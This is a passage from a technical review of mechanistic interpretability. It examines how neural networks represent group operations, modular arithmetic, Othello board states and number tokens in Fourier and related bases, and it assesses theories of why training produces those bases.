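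Both groups have four one-dimensional and 25 two-dimensional irreps. All of the dihedral group's irreps can be written with real numbers. The page describes the dicyclic group's two-dimensional irreps as *quaternionic*, meaning that their matrices need complex numbers even though their characters are real, but this is true of only 13 of the 25. The irrep numbered k represents the smallest rotation as k/52 of a turn. It represents the half-turn as the identity matrix when k is even and as the negative of the identity when k is odd, so the 12 irreps with even k are real and the 13 with odd k are quaternionic. The contrast between the groups is therefore less complete than the experiment's design suggests.

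The researcher trained a one-layer transformer on each group from 38 random starts and made three comparisons:

- *Coset probes.* A linear probe tried to read from the residual stream which coset of a given subgroup contains the product, and it was often right every time. The researcher compared it with a control that used only the irreps on which the network concentrated. (A control with all the irreps would be meaningless, because together they can express any function on the group.) The probe's accuracy was on average 0.055 lower than the control's for the dihedral group and 0.044 lower for the dicyclic group, so the probes found no coset information beyond those irreps.
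- *Matrix structure.* The full matrices ρ(abc⁻¹) explained more of the variance of the logits than their traces did, by 0.074 for the dihedral group and 0.055 for the dicyclic group. With 27 pairs of runs, this difference was not significant (p = 0.25).
- *Learnability.* The dihedral group was clearly easier to learn. Its networks grokked in 35 of 38 runs, after about 20,000 passes through the training data on average. The dicyclic networks grokked in 29 runs and took about 40,000 passes, and six of them never got beyond memorising. Networks without attention showed the same difference in speed.

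This was the researcher's first project in mechanistic interpretability, and it covers one pair of groups. The page describes the matrix result as a real null rather than a sign of too little data, but the difference became significant when the researcher increased the number of paired runs to 105 (0.063 against 0.038, p = 0.002). It was also in the opposite direction from the researcher's prediction. The difference in learnability held up over 138 runs per group, but it may depend on network size. In a small check with four runs per group, transformers four times as wide learned both groups about equally fast.

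The coset result has a more basic problem: the probes tested only *normal* subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. As Stander and colleagues point out, the only normal subgroup of S₅ that could be useful is the group of even permutations. Apart from the sign circuit, their coset account relies on subgroups that are not normal, such as the permutations that leave object 1 in place. The dihedral group has 52 similar subgroups, each containing only the identity and one reflection, and the dicyclic group has no counterpart. The probes therefore left out the subgroups for which the coset account most clearly predicts a difference.

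Even for the subgroups it covers, the control can't refute the coset account. Coset tests also concentrate on a few irreps, so a control based on those irreps could detect the cosets too. The result should therefore be near zero whether the coset account or the ρ-set account is correct.

The dicyclic group's irreps do allow a sharper test. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps, every element except the identity moves every nonzero vector, so a unit that uses only one of these 12 can't be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. But a network that computes every product correctly must use at least one quaternionic irrep, because all the others map the half-turn to the identity and so can't distinguish an element from the same element followed by a half-turn. If such a network relies on any of those 12 irreps, coset tests alone can't explain how it multiplies.

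## Theories of why training produces these bases

The analyses so far started from trained weights and looked for a basis that makes them simple. A theory of training instead predicts the weights from the task and the training procedure. If it predicts the basis before anyone looks inside the network, a match can't come from the analyst's choice of coordinates. The theories below have this advantage only in part, because researchers developed them after finding waves in trained networks. Their more informative predictions are about details, such as the order in which frequencies appear or the basis that a different task should produce.

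### Waves maximise the margin

A network's *margin* on a pair of inputs is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit, and its margin on a dataset is its smallest margin on any pair. Doubling all the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so a fair comparison fixes the overall size of the weights. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out which networks have the largest margin under this constraint for addition modulo a prime p.

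Their network has one layer of units that square their input. Each unit has three lists of p weights, u, v and w, and adds $(u_a+v_b)^2w_c$ to the logit for c. The argument has four steps:

1. Replace the smallest lead by the average lead over all input pairs and all wrong answers. This average is never smaller than the margin, and it is a sum of separate contributions from the units.
2. Write one unit's contribution in the Fourier basis. Up to a constant factor, it is

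$$\sum_{k=1}^{p-1}\hat u(k)\,\hat v(k)\,\overline{\hat w(k)},$$

where the bar marks the complex conjugate. No term mixes different frequencies.

3. Each term is a product of three amplitudes, but the limit on weight size applies to the sum of their squares. A unit therefore contributes most if it puts all its weight on one frequency. Splitting the weight evenly between two frequencies would divide each amplitude by √2 and each product by 2√2, so the two products together would reach only 71 per cent of the original.
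4. A suitable network of 4(p − 1) such units gives the right answer the same lead over every wrong answer on every pair. Its margin then equals the highest possible average, so no network can do better.

Any other network with this margin must also consist of single-frequency units in which the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w. It must use every frequency, because the wrong answers tie only if every frequency contributes, as in the earlier modulo-7 example.

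A network can add correctly without using waves. Morwani and colleagues constructed one that memorises each pair of inputs with two units and spreads its weights evenly over all frequencies. They argue that training doesn't produce this network because its margin is smaller. But the networks they trained, which added modulo 71, had only 500 units, and this construction would need 10,082, so its absence from those networks doesn't test the margin argument.

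In the trained networks with the squaring activation, almost all of each unit's embedding was at one frequency. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the share was about 90 per cent. The theorem uses a less common measure of weight size, which sums the cubes of the lengths of the units' weight vectors instead of the squares used in weight decay. It describes the best solutions of the training objective as the penalty on the weights approaches zero, but doesn't prove that training finds them.

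A second theorem covers groups whose irreps are all real, under a condition that holds for permutations of up to five objects. It predicts that each unit uses a single irrep and that every irrep except the trivial one appears. For S₅, the theorem requires at least 1,190 units. Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 2,000, and it matched the prediction, with more units for the higher-dimensional irreps. The theorem doesn't apply to much smaller networks, such as the 128-unit networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained, which never learned the six-dimensional irrep.

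### Networks that ignore a symmetry

A function is *invariant* to a group if its output stays the same when an element of the group transforms the input, as when a classifier gives a picture the same label however it is rotated. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) proved, without reference to training, that under certain conditions invariance alone forces the weights into the group's Fourier basis.

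The cyclic case is short. Suppose the input is a list of n numbers arranged in a circle, and a unit outputs the squared absolute value of a weighted sum with complex weights W(0), W(1) and so on. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. If the output never changes, the shifted weights compute the same function as the original ones. For this kind of unit, that is possible only if the two sets of weights differ by a constant factor ω of absolute value 1:

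$$W(g+1)=\omega\,W(g).$$

After n steps the weights return to their starting values, so ωⁿ = 1 and W is a complex wave of whole-number frequency. For other groups, matrices replace the single weights and irreducible representations replace the waves. The weights form the complete Fourier transform only if those of different units are also orthogonal.

The complex weights are a serious restriction, because a real factor of absolute value 1 can only be 1 or −1. A single real unit of this kind could therefore be invariant only if its weights were constant or alternated in sign. The result covers only the first layer of a deep network, and Marchetti and colleagues leave the case of attention open. Modular addition doesn't fit the simple case, because shifting one of the two numbers changes the answer.

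They also trained small networks on pairs of inputs related by an unknown group element. For three groups, including the six permutations of three objects, they recovered the full multiplication table from the weights. However, they had matched the sizes of the weight matrices to the dimensions of the group's irreps and used a penalty to push the weights towards orthogonality, so some of the structure they recovered was built into the set-up.

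### The order in which frequencies appear

The margin argument describes where training should end. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how training gets there in two-layer networks whose weights start out very small. The loss of such networks often stays flat for long stretches between sudden drops. During a flat stretch, most units are *dormant*, meaning too small to affect the output. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction that correlates best with the network's remaining error. Kunin and colleagues call this correlation *utility*. Once a unit is large enough to affect the output, it becomes active, and the active units together reduce the loss. This changes the remaining error, and the cycle repeats.

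To apply this to modular addition, they encoded the numbers with a template, a list of p values. The network receives two copies of the template, one shifted by a places and the other by b, and must output the template shifted by a + b places. Utility is highest for a unit that uses only the template's strongest frequency, and this maximum utility is proportional to the cube of that frequency's coefficient. Once the network has learned this frequency, the error no longer contains it, and the next strongest frequency gives the highest utility.

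The experiment used p = 20 and a template made of three waves, with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. According to the theory, the loss should start at 6.56 and drop to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. A network of 18 units learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and a simulation of the theory closely matched the network's training.

This predicts an order for the frequencies, but it doesn't test whether waves emerge, because the template already consisted of waves. In the usual encoding, which gives each number its own separate input, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory predicts no order. That is at least consistent with the networks of Nanda and colleagues, whose key frequencies varied with the random starting weights.

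### Competition within a unit

If the data favour no frequency, the starting weights have to break the tie. He and colleagues explain how in their work on modular addition. A random unit starts with a little of every frequency. For one frequency, let α and β be its amplitudes in the unit's input and output weights, and let D be twice the input phase minus the output phase. While the weights are small, these quantities change at the rates

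$$\dot\alpha\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D\approx-\left(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)p\sin D.$$

No other frequency appears in these equations. A frequency's amplitude grows fastest when D is zero, and it grows faster as it gets larger. Suppose two frequencies both have D = 0 and α = √2β, and one starts with a 10 per cent larger amplitude. By the time the larger amplitude has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only tenfold. He et al. compare this to a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting amplitude and phase. They prove that if the amplitudes start equal, the frequency with D closest to zero comes to dominate the unit.

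The equations also drive D to zero, which explains the doubled phases that Yip and colleagues found in trained weights. But this derivation is not independent of the margin argument because, as He and colleagues point out, lowering the loss while the weights are small amounts to raising the average margin. With the usual encoding, the utility defined by Kunin and colleagues reduces to the same sum of triple products.

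In June 2026, He and colleagues extended the result to every finite group with the theorem on single irreps and rank-one matrices described earlier. In their proof, training moves a unit's weights so as to increase an energy function. They show that every resting point other than the single-irrep solutions is either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero. For commutative groups only, they also show that a unit ends up with whichever irrep is dominant at the start, and that each non-trivial irrep is equally likely when the starting weights are random.

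### Do the derivations presuppose the basis?

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues object that He and colleagues' analysis of modular addition expands the weights in Fourier modes from the start. The analysis therefore assumes that the Fourier basis is relevant to the task, when a theory should explain why it is.

He and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion after seeing waves in trained weights, so the objection is fair about how they found the result, but it doesn't make their proof circular. Any weights can be written in the Fourier basis, and they derive the separation of the frequencies, which most other bases would not give. The charge of circularity applies better to one of their simplifying assumptions, that each unit starts with a single frequency. Under that assumption they prove only that the unit keeps its frequency, although their later result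 on competition starts from several frequencies.

Wang and colleagues try to derive the modes from the training data. For each value x of the first number, they tabulate how often each second number y occurs with each label z. In addition modulo p, the label is always y + x, so the table is a matrix $S_x$ that shifts a list by x places, up to a constant factor. They show that these matrices determine the leading part of the gradient when the weights are small. Shifts commute, so the matrices share a set of eigenvectors, directions that each matrix only multiplies by a number. The entries of an eigenvector of the one-place shift must change by the same factor at every step and return to the starting value after p steps. This is the condition from the invariance argument, and its solutions are the Fourier modes.

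For the bitwise XOR of two numbers from 0 to 63, which compares their binary digits, the shared eigenvectors instead form the *Hadamard basis*. Its members take only the values 1 and −1, depending on whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. In a trained network, the units that grew large did become sparse in this basis. The second theorem of Morwani and colleagues already covers this case, because XOR is also a group operation and the Hadamard functions are its irreps.

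The approximation did fairly well in tests. Its gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true gradient. In a network that added modulo 7, about half of the 50 units developed a dominant frequency, and the theory predicted the right one for 93 per cent of those. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, since there are only three frequencies.

Wang and colleagues obtain the basis without assuming waves, but only for commutative operations. The corresponding matrices for permutations don't commute and have no complete set of shared eigenvectors. The data also don't determine what a network learns. Without weight decay, their network fitted every training example, including those with random labels, and got none of the test pairs right.

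### From the basis to the algorithm

The theories make different assumptions and predict different things:

| Work | Activation | Training data | Main prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | x² | All pairs | One frequency or irrep per unit, all of them present |
| Marchetti and colleagues | Several, with complex weights | None specified | Fourier basis in the first layer |
| Kunin and colleagues | x² | All pairs | Order of the frequencies |
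| He and colleagues, modular addition | x², with an extension to ReLU | All pairs | Which frequency dominates a unit, doubled phases |
| He and colleagues, finite groups | x² | All pairs | One irrep per unit, rank-one matrices |
| Wang and colleagues | Smooth and curved at zero | All pairs or a random sample | Basis for commutative operations, aligned phases |

All the results on modular addition and group composition concern networks with a single layer of units. Only Wang and colleagues allow for pairs missing from the training data, and they trained their network on 80 per cent of all pairs, with a tenth of the labels replaced at random. Their formula's bound on the variance of the sampling error would be about six times as large if they had trained on 30 per cent, as Nanda and colleagues did.

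For these small networks, the theories predict much of the algorithm as well as the basis. Squaring $u_a+v_b$ produces the product $2u_av_b$, the phase rule turns this product into a wave in a + b − c, and evenly spread phases cancel most of the rest. But these networks can multiply only in their activation, and none of the derivations covers attention, where the choice between Clock and Pizza arises. For permutations, the June proof predicts single irreps and rank-one matrices, but not the small sets of vectors that make trained units constant on cosets.

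The margin argument also predicts that a network uses every frequency, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five of 56. ReLU and ordinary weight decay don't seem to explain this, since the ReLU networks that Morwani and colleagues trained spread their units almost evenly over the frequencies. The difference might come from the transformer's attention or from its training on a smaller share of the possible pairs, but nobody has yet derived it from a theory.

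## Modular multiplication and Othello: when the obvious labels hide the structure

The obvious order of the inputs, 0, 1, 2 and so on, works for a Fourier transform when the task is modular addition. Modular multiplication needs a different order, and in the obvious one, a network whose units are almost perfect waves can look like noise. Researchers had a similar problem with a network trained on the board game Othello. They looked for black and white discs in its activations, but a different pair of labels would have made the pattern much simpler.

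### Multiplication as addition

The numbers 1 to p − 1 form a group under multiplication modulo a prime p. Zero has no inverse, so the group excludes it. The group is cyclic, which means the powers of some number g, called a *primitive root*, include every element. For example, 2 is a primitive root modulo 5 because its powers are 1, 2, 4 and 3, after which they repeat. The *discrete logarithm* of a number is the exponent that g needs to produce it, so for g = 2 modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 have discrete logarithms 0, 1, 2 and 3.

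Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo p − 1. For example, 3 × 4 = 2 modulo 5, and the logarithms give 3 + 2 = 1 modulo 4. The group's irreps are therefore waves along the logarithm:

$$\chi_k(a)=e^{2\pi i k\log_g(a)/(p-1)}.$$

The analyst has nothing to tune, because choosing another primitive root multiplies every logarithm by the same constant, which reorders the frequencies without changing the sizes of the peaks.

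For p = 5 and k = 2, the wave takes the values 1, −1, 1, −1 on the numbers 1, 2, 4, 3. This is the fastest possible wave on four points. In numerical order, the same values are 1, −1, −1, 1 on 1, 2, 3, 4. With the value 0 at zero, the ordinary Fourier transform gives

$$\hat f(1)=2\cos72^\circ-2\cos144^\circ=\sqrt5,\qquad \hat f(2)=2\cos144^\circ-2\cos72^\circ=-\sqrt5.$$

The coefficients at 4 and 3 repeat these two, and the coefficient at 0 is zero. Both ordinary frequencies are equally strong, so the spectrum has no peak.

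The same thing happens for every prime. Let χ be any of the waves except the constant one, with χ(0) = 0. For an ordinary frequency m other than zero, the substitution s = mt only reorders the terms of the sum:

$$\hat\chi(m)=\sum_{t}\chi(t)\,e^{-2\pi i mt/p}=\overline{\chi(m)}\sum_{s}\chi(s)\,e^{-2\pi i s/p}=\overline{\chi(m)}\,\hat\chi(1).$$

Since χ(m) has absolute value 1, the p − 1 coefficients at nonzero frequencies all have the same size. The coefficient at frequency zero is the sum of χ over the whole group, which is zero. The squared sizes of the coefficients add up to p times the sum of the squared sizes of χ's values, or p(p − 1), so each nonzero coefficient has size √p. A single wave along the logarithm is therefore spread evenly over the nonzero ordinary frequencies, with smaller peaks than random numbers would usually have.

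### What networks trained on multiplication contain

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) observed this flat spectrum in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97 and examined the weights in the ordinary Fourier basis. The weights had a few strong frequencies for addition, but all frequencies were about equally strong for multiplication, with larger cosine than sine components. They concluded that multiplication needs quite different representations from addition.

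One of their own experiments suggested a closer relationship. They took a transformer that had grokked addition, froze everything except the embedding and output weights, and trained those afresh on multiplication. With little training data, the network grokked sooner than one trained from scratch, and the transfer from multiplication to addition also worked. Freezing the embeddings instead hindered learning. One would expect these results if both networks add angles in the same way and differ only in the angle they assign to each number. The evidence is suggestive at best, because frozen layers from a subtraction network didn't help even with subtraction.

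Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. Nguyen then analysed the same trained network in both orders:

| Measure | Numerical order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of the embedding's spectrum (Gini coefficient, 0 if flat) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
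| Units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a unit's strongest frequency | 5.4% | 92.5% |

The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 corresponds to the wave in the modulo-5 example, and its value depends only on whether a number is a square modulo 113. Networks for ten primes from 59 to 113 each had four to seven key frequencies. About 80 per cent of random starts modulo 113 led to the same kind of solution.

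Nguyen concludes that the network runs the Clock algorithm on logarithms. The spectra are strong evidence that the logarithmic basis describes the network compactly. The evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker, because Nguyen inferred those steps from spectra and heat maps of the units and reports no ablations.

The logarithm may also explain why Furuta and colleagues saw more cosines than sines. Since −1 equals g to the power (p − 1)/2, a logarithmic wave of even frequency has the same value at a and −a, so its ordinary Fourier transform contains no sines. Three of the four key frequencies in Nguyen's network are even.

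Reordering could in principle make any task look tidier, so *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) compared multiplication and addition modulo 97. In the leading direction of the analysis, logarithmic order raised the concentration on one frequency from 0.054 to 0.32 for multiplication, but reduced it to 20–30% of its original value for addition.

In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) reordered the weights by discrete logarithm before transforming them, although Nguyen says they also made the flat-spectrum mistake. A year earlier, in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) had reported that a two-layer network could learn modular multiplication, but he had no formula for its weights. Doshi and colleagues gave a formula for networks with a squaring activation, in which the weights are cosines of the discrete logarithm with random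 phases and one extra unit handles zero. When they trained a network with 500 units on multiplication modulo 97, its weights became periodic in logarithmic order as it grokked.

The pattern also appears outside neural networks. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing an input with the training examples. Between rounds of fitting, they reweighted the inputs according to how strongly each affected the output. For multiplication modulo 61, the matrices of these weights looked unstructured. After the researchers reordered the rows and columns by logarithm, the entries were nearly constant along each diagonal, as they were for addition. The Fourier basis turns such a block into a diagonal matrix.

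Mallinar and colleagues also built the pattern into the inputs of a neural network, using a random matrix whose entries were constant along each diagonal when its rows and columns were in logarithmic order. Trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs, the network got every test pair right within several hundred passes, but without the matrix it still hadn't done so after 3,000. So the logarithmic order helps a network learn the task and helps an analyst describe the result.

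Knowing the right labels also helps to predict which tasks networks can learn. Doshi and colleagues hypothesise that a network will generalise perfectly if the task has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)) modulo p, where g₁, g₂ and h can be any functions. Multiplication of nonzero numbers has this form because g₁ and g₂ can take discrete logarithms and h can raise a primitive root to the power of their sum. Their two-layer networks, trained on half of all pairs modulo 97, computed (4a + b²)³ correctly on every test pair. Adding the term ab, which breaks the form, reduced test accuracy to 2.3 per cent.

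Transformers can sometimes learn polynomials that lack the form, at least partly. Subtracting b from (5a³ + 2b⁴)² also breaks the form, but accuracy modulo 97 fell only to 72 per cent. Furuta and colleagues' transformers also grokked a² + ab + b², which doesn't have the form, when trained on 80 per cent of the pairs.

The discrete logarithm is also limited, because it is defined only for numbers with a multiplicative inverse. Modulo 165, the main case in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, only 80 of the 165 numbers have one.

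### Probing for black and white

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore recolour discs far across the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only the sequence of squares played, not the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training.

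To test whether the network represented the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of 20.4 to 23.1 per cent, depending on the layer, which was little better than the 26.7 to 28.9 per cent for an untrained network. The error rate of probes with one hidden ReLU layer fell to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, but stayed above 25 per cent on the untrained network.

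They then tested whether the network used this information. Starting from a real position, they used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board and that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

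### Mine and yours

The network predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as mine, yours or empty from that player's point of view. The error rate fell below 1 per cent. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got almost the same result with a network they trained themselves. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

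| Study | Linear probe, black or white | Nonlinear probe, black or white | Linear probe, mine or yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20.4% | 1.7% | Not tested |
| Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | 25.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 24.2% | Not tested | 0.5% |

Simple algebra shows why a linear probe failed to recover the colours. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then c = mt, where 1 means black. If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can form only weighted sums of them. When the four combinations of m and t are equally common, every such sum is uncorrelated with mt, so a trained probe does no better than chance.

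The guessing accounts for the 25 per cent error rate. About half the squares are occupied in an average position, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Unlike a linear probe, a ReLU layer can compute the product from absolute values, as the sign circuit for permutations does. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suggested that the nonlinear probe had learned to do something like this.

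Nanda got the idea for the new labels from the network's activity. He noticed units that fired on every other move, including one that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. A linear probe trained only on positions with the same player to move read colours almost perfectly. It also worked reasonably well on the other positions once he reversed its output. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted a hidden linear representation beforehand, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

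"Mine" and "yours" are not a basis in the classical sense, because they come from no theorem and they relabel the property that a probe has to predict, whereas the discrete logarithm relabels the inputs. The Othello case belongs here because the mistake has the same source. Black and white were natural labels for people watching a game, and when a search with those labels failed, the failure looked like a fact about the network rather than about the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They point out that if a unit stored the square of a distance, an analyst interested in distance would find its representation nonlinear, while one interested in squared distance would find it linear.

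### What the interventions could establish

With the new labels, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could edit the model's representation of the board by adding a single probe direction to the residual stream at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way led to 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Erasing a disc led to 0.02, compared with 2.73. This simpler method worked at least as well as gradient descent through a nonlinear probe.

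The earlier interventions correctly showed that the network used the board state, but they couldn't have shown that "black" and "white" were unsuitable labels. Within one position, the player to move is fixed, so turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. An analyst can distinguish the two labellings only by comparing positions with different players to move.

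A probe might also score well by exploiting regularities in where discs tend to lie. To test this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that includes every disc placement but no later colour changes. The linear probe for mine and yours was 98.6 per cent accurate, closing 92 per cent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. The network must therefore represent the effects of captures. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found a direction for discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting this direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

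Later work starts from the relative labels. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses the probes to check its descriptions of individual units. Because square and colour are distinct concepts, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) looks for structure that probing each square separately leaves out.

However, the board only partly explains how the network chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could often read all the legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares remain empty. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors against a baseline of 1.99, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

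Even with suitable labels, the board state that a probe reads from a network may have no effect on the moves the network predicts. Hazineh and colleagues used linear probes to read the board from one-layer networks, the smallest of which predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, but changing the represented board didn't change the predictions as it should have. In their eight-layer network, interventions worked mainly in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probes were 99.5 per cent accurate.

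## Number tokens: Fourier peaks without usable structure

In modular multiplication and Othello, unsuitable labels hid structure in the networks. For numbers in language models, the risk is that the labels suggest structure the networks lack. The models' representations of numbers show clear Fourier peaks when the numbers are listed in their usual order, but the same peaks appear in data that no model has processed.

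A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and stores an embedding for each one. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so an analyst can list these 1,000 embeddings in order and apply the Fourier transform to each coordinate. In this setting, researchers usually describe a wave by its *period*, the number of steps it takes to repeat. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, and similar patterns in other models. Two years later, the same four researchers and Mikhail Belkin concluded in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that such a peak alone implies rather little.

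### Peaks without a model

Fu and colleagues found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all the systems they examined: transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that compute one vector per word from the words around it. A list of how often each number occurs in text also had peaks at these periods.

The list has peaks because people prefer round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) counted 1.7 million numbers in a 100-million-word corpus and found that round numbers were more frequent than other numbers of similar size. A list with a 1 at every multiple of ten and a 0 everywhere else repeats every ten steps, so apart from a constant it contains only waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Period 2 appears because every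 multiple of ten is even. If 15, 25 and the other odd multiples of five are also common, periods 5 and 2.5 get stronger and the others weaker.

An embedding would have these peaks if one of its directions encoded how common a number is. That direction would help little with arithmetic. It would barely distinguish 536 from 537, which are about equally common because neither is round and they are almost the same size. It would also put 10 far from 990, even though both end in 0, because small numbers are much more common than large ones.

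Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, report that eight models from three families have the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. They chose 63 because it was the largest count that gave perfect agreement. The models may agree partly because they all learned from text with the same preference for round numbers. OLMo 2 32B, which was too large for that survey, is an exception to the pattern. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found little sign of waves in its embeddings, though the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong.

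### What a linear probe needs

To use a number's last digit, or whether it is even, later steps of a network need more than a peak. It helps if numbers with the same remainder on division by T lie close together, so that a linear classifier can separate the T groups. Let e(n) be the embedding of n, for n from 0 to N − 1, where T divides N. Let $C_r$ be the class of numbers with remainder r, $\mu_r$ the average embedding in that class, and $\mu$ the average over all numbers. Two matrices describe how the classes are spread:

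$$S_B=\frac1T\sum_{r}(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^{\top},\qquad S_W=\frac1N\sum_{r}\sum_{n\in C_r}(e(n)-\mu_r)(e(n)-\mu_r)^{\top}.$$

The *between-class scatter* $S_B$ measures how far apart the class averages are. The *within-class scatter* $S_W$ measures how far the embeddings in each class are from that class's average. A linear probe works well if $S_B$ is large compared with $S_W$.

The Fourier transform determines only the total size of the between-class scatter $S_B$, measured by its trace. Let $\Phi_T$ be the power at period T, the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all non-constant waves that repeat after T steps. Averaging over a class leaves these waves unchanged and cancels all others, so the trace of $S_B$ equals $\Phi_T/N$. The within-class scatter comes from the other waves.

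Fu and colleagues present a theorem in two parts. The first part is that if $\Phi_T$ is zero, the class averages coincide and no linear probe can beat chance. The claim about probes is slightly too strong. If the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 are at 1, 1 and −2, both classes average zero, but a cut at zero classifies four of the six numbers correctly. The claim does hold for a probe fitted to all the numbers by logistic regression, because when equal-sized classes have the same average, the best solution gives every class the same probability whatever the embedding.

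The second part says that $\Phi_T$ can be as large as one likes while every linear classifier stays within a hair of chance. The proof writes each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T before n, and places it on a line at

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm.$$

Both terms have to lie on the same line, because if they lay on independent axes, as the project's web page describes them, a probe could ignore the second term. The table shows the numbers 0 to 9 with T = 2 and A = 1.

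| B | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Power at period 2 | Power at period 2.5 | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.007 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 60% |

The power at period 2 never changes, because Bm has the same average over the even numbers as over the odd ones. But as B grows, the two classes mix until they alternate along the line. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most T intervals, one per class, and in an interval that covers complete cycles of alternating classes, it classifies only one number in T correctly. Fu and colleagues show that the accuracy is then at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N, which is 60 per cent here and approaches 50 per cent for longer lists.

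In the last row, each number's embedding is the number itself, and the power at period 2 is no longer a peak, because the neighbouring frequency has more. The proof has this weakness in general because it requires B to be larger than (T − 1)A, and at such values the wave of period T barely stands out from its neighbours, if at all. A smaller B and a longer list of numbers fix this. With B = 0.4 and 1,000 numbers, the power at period 2 is 25 times that of the neighbouring frequency, but the best linear classifier is right 50.3 per cent of the time. So even a tall, isolated peak doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can separate odd from even.

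### The same peaks in different models

To find out when real embeddings have separable classes, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They scored linear probes on the number embeddings with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

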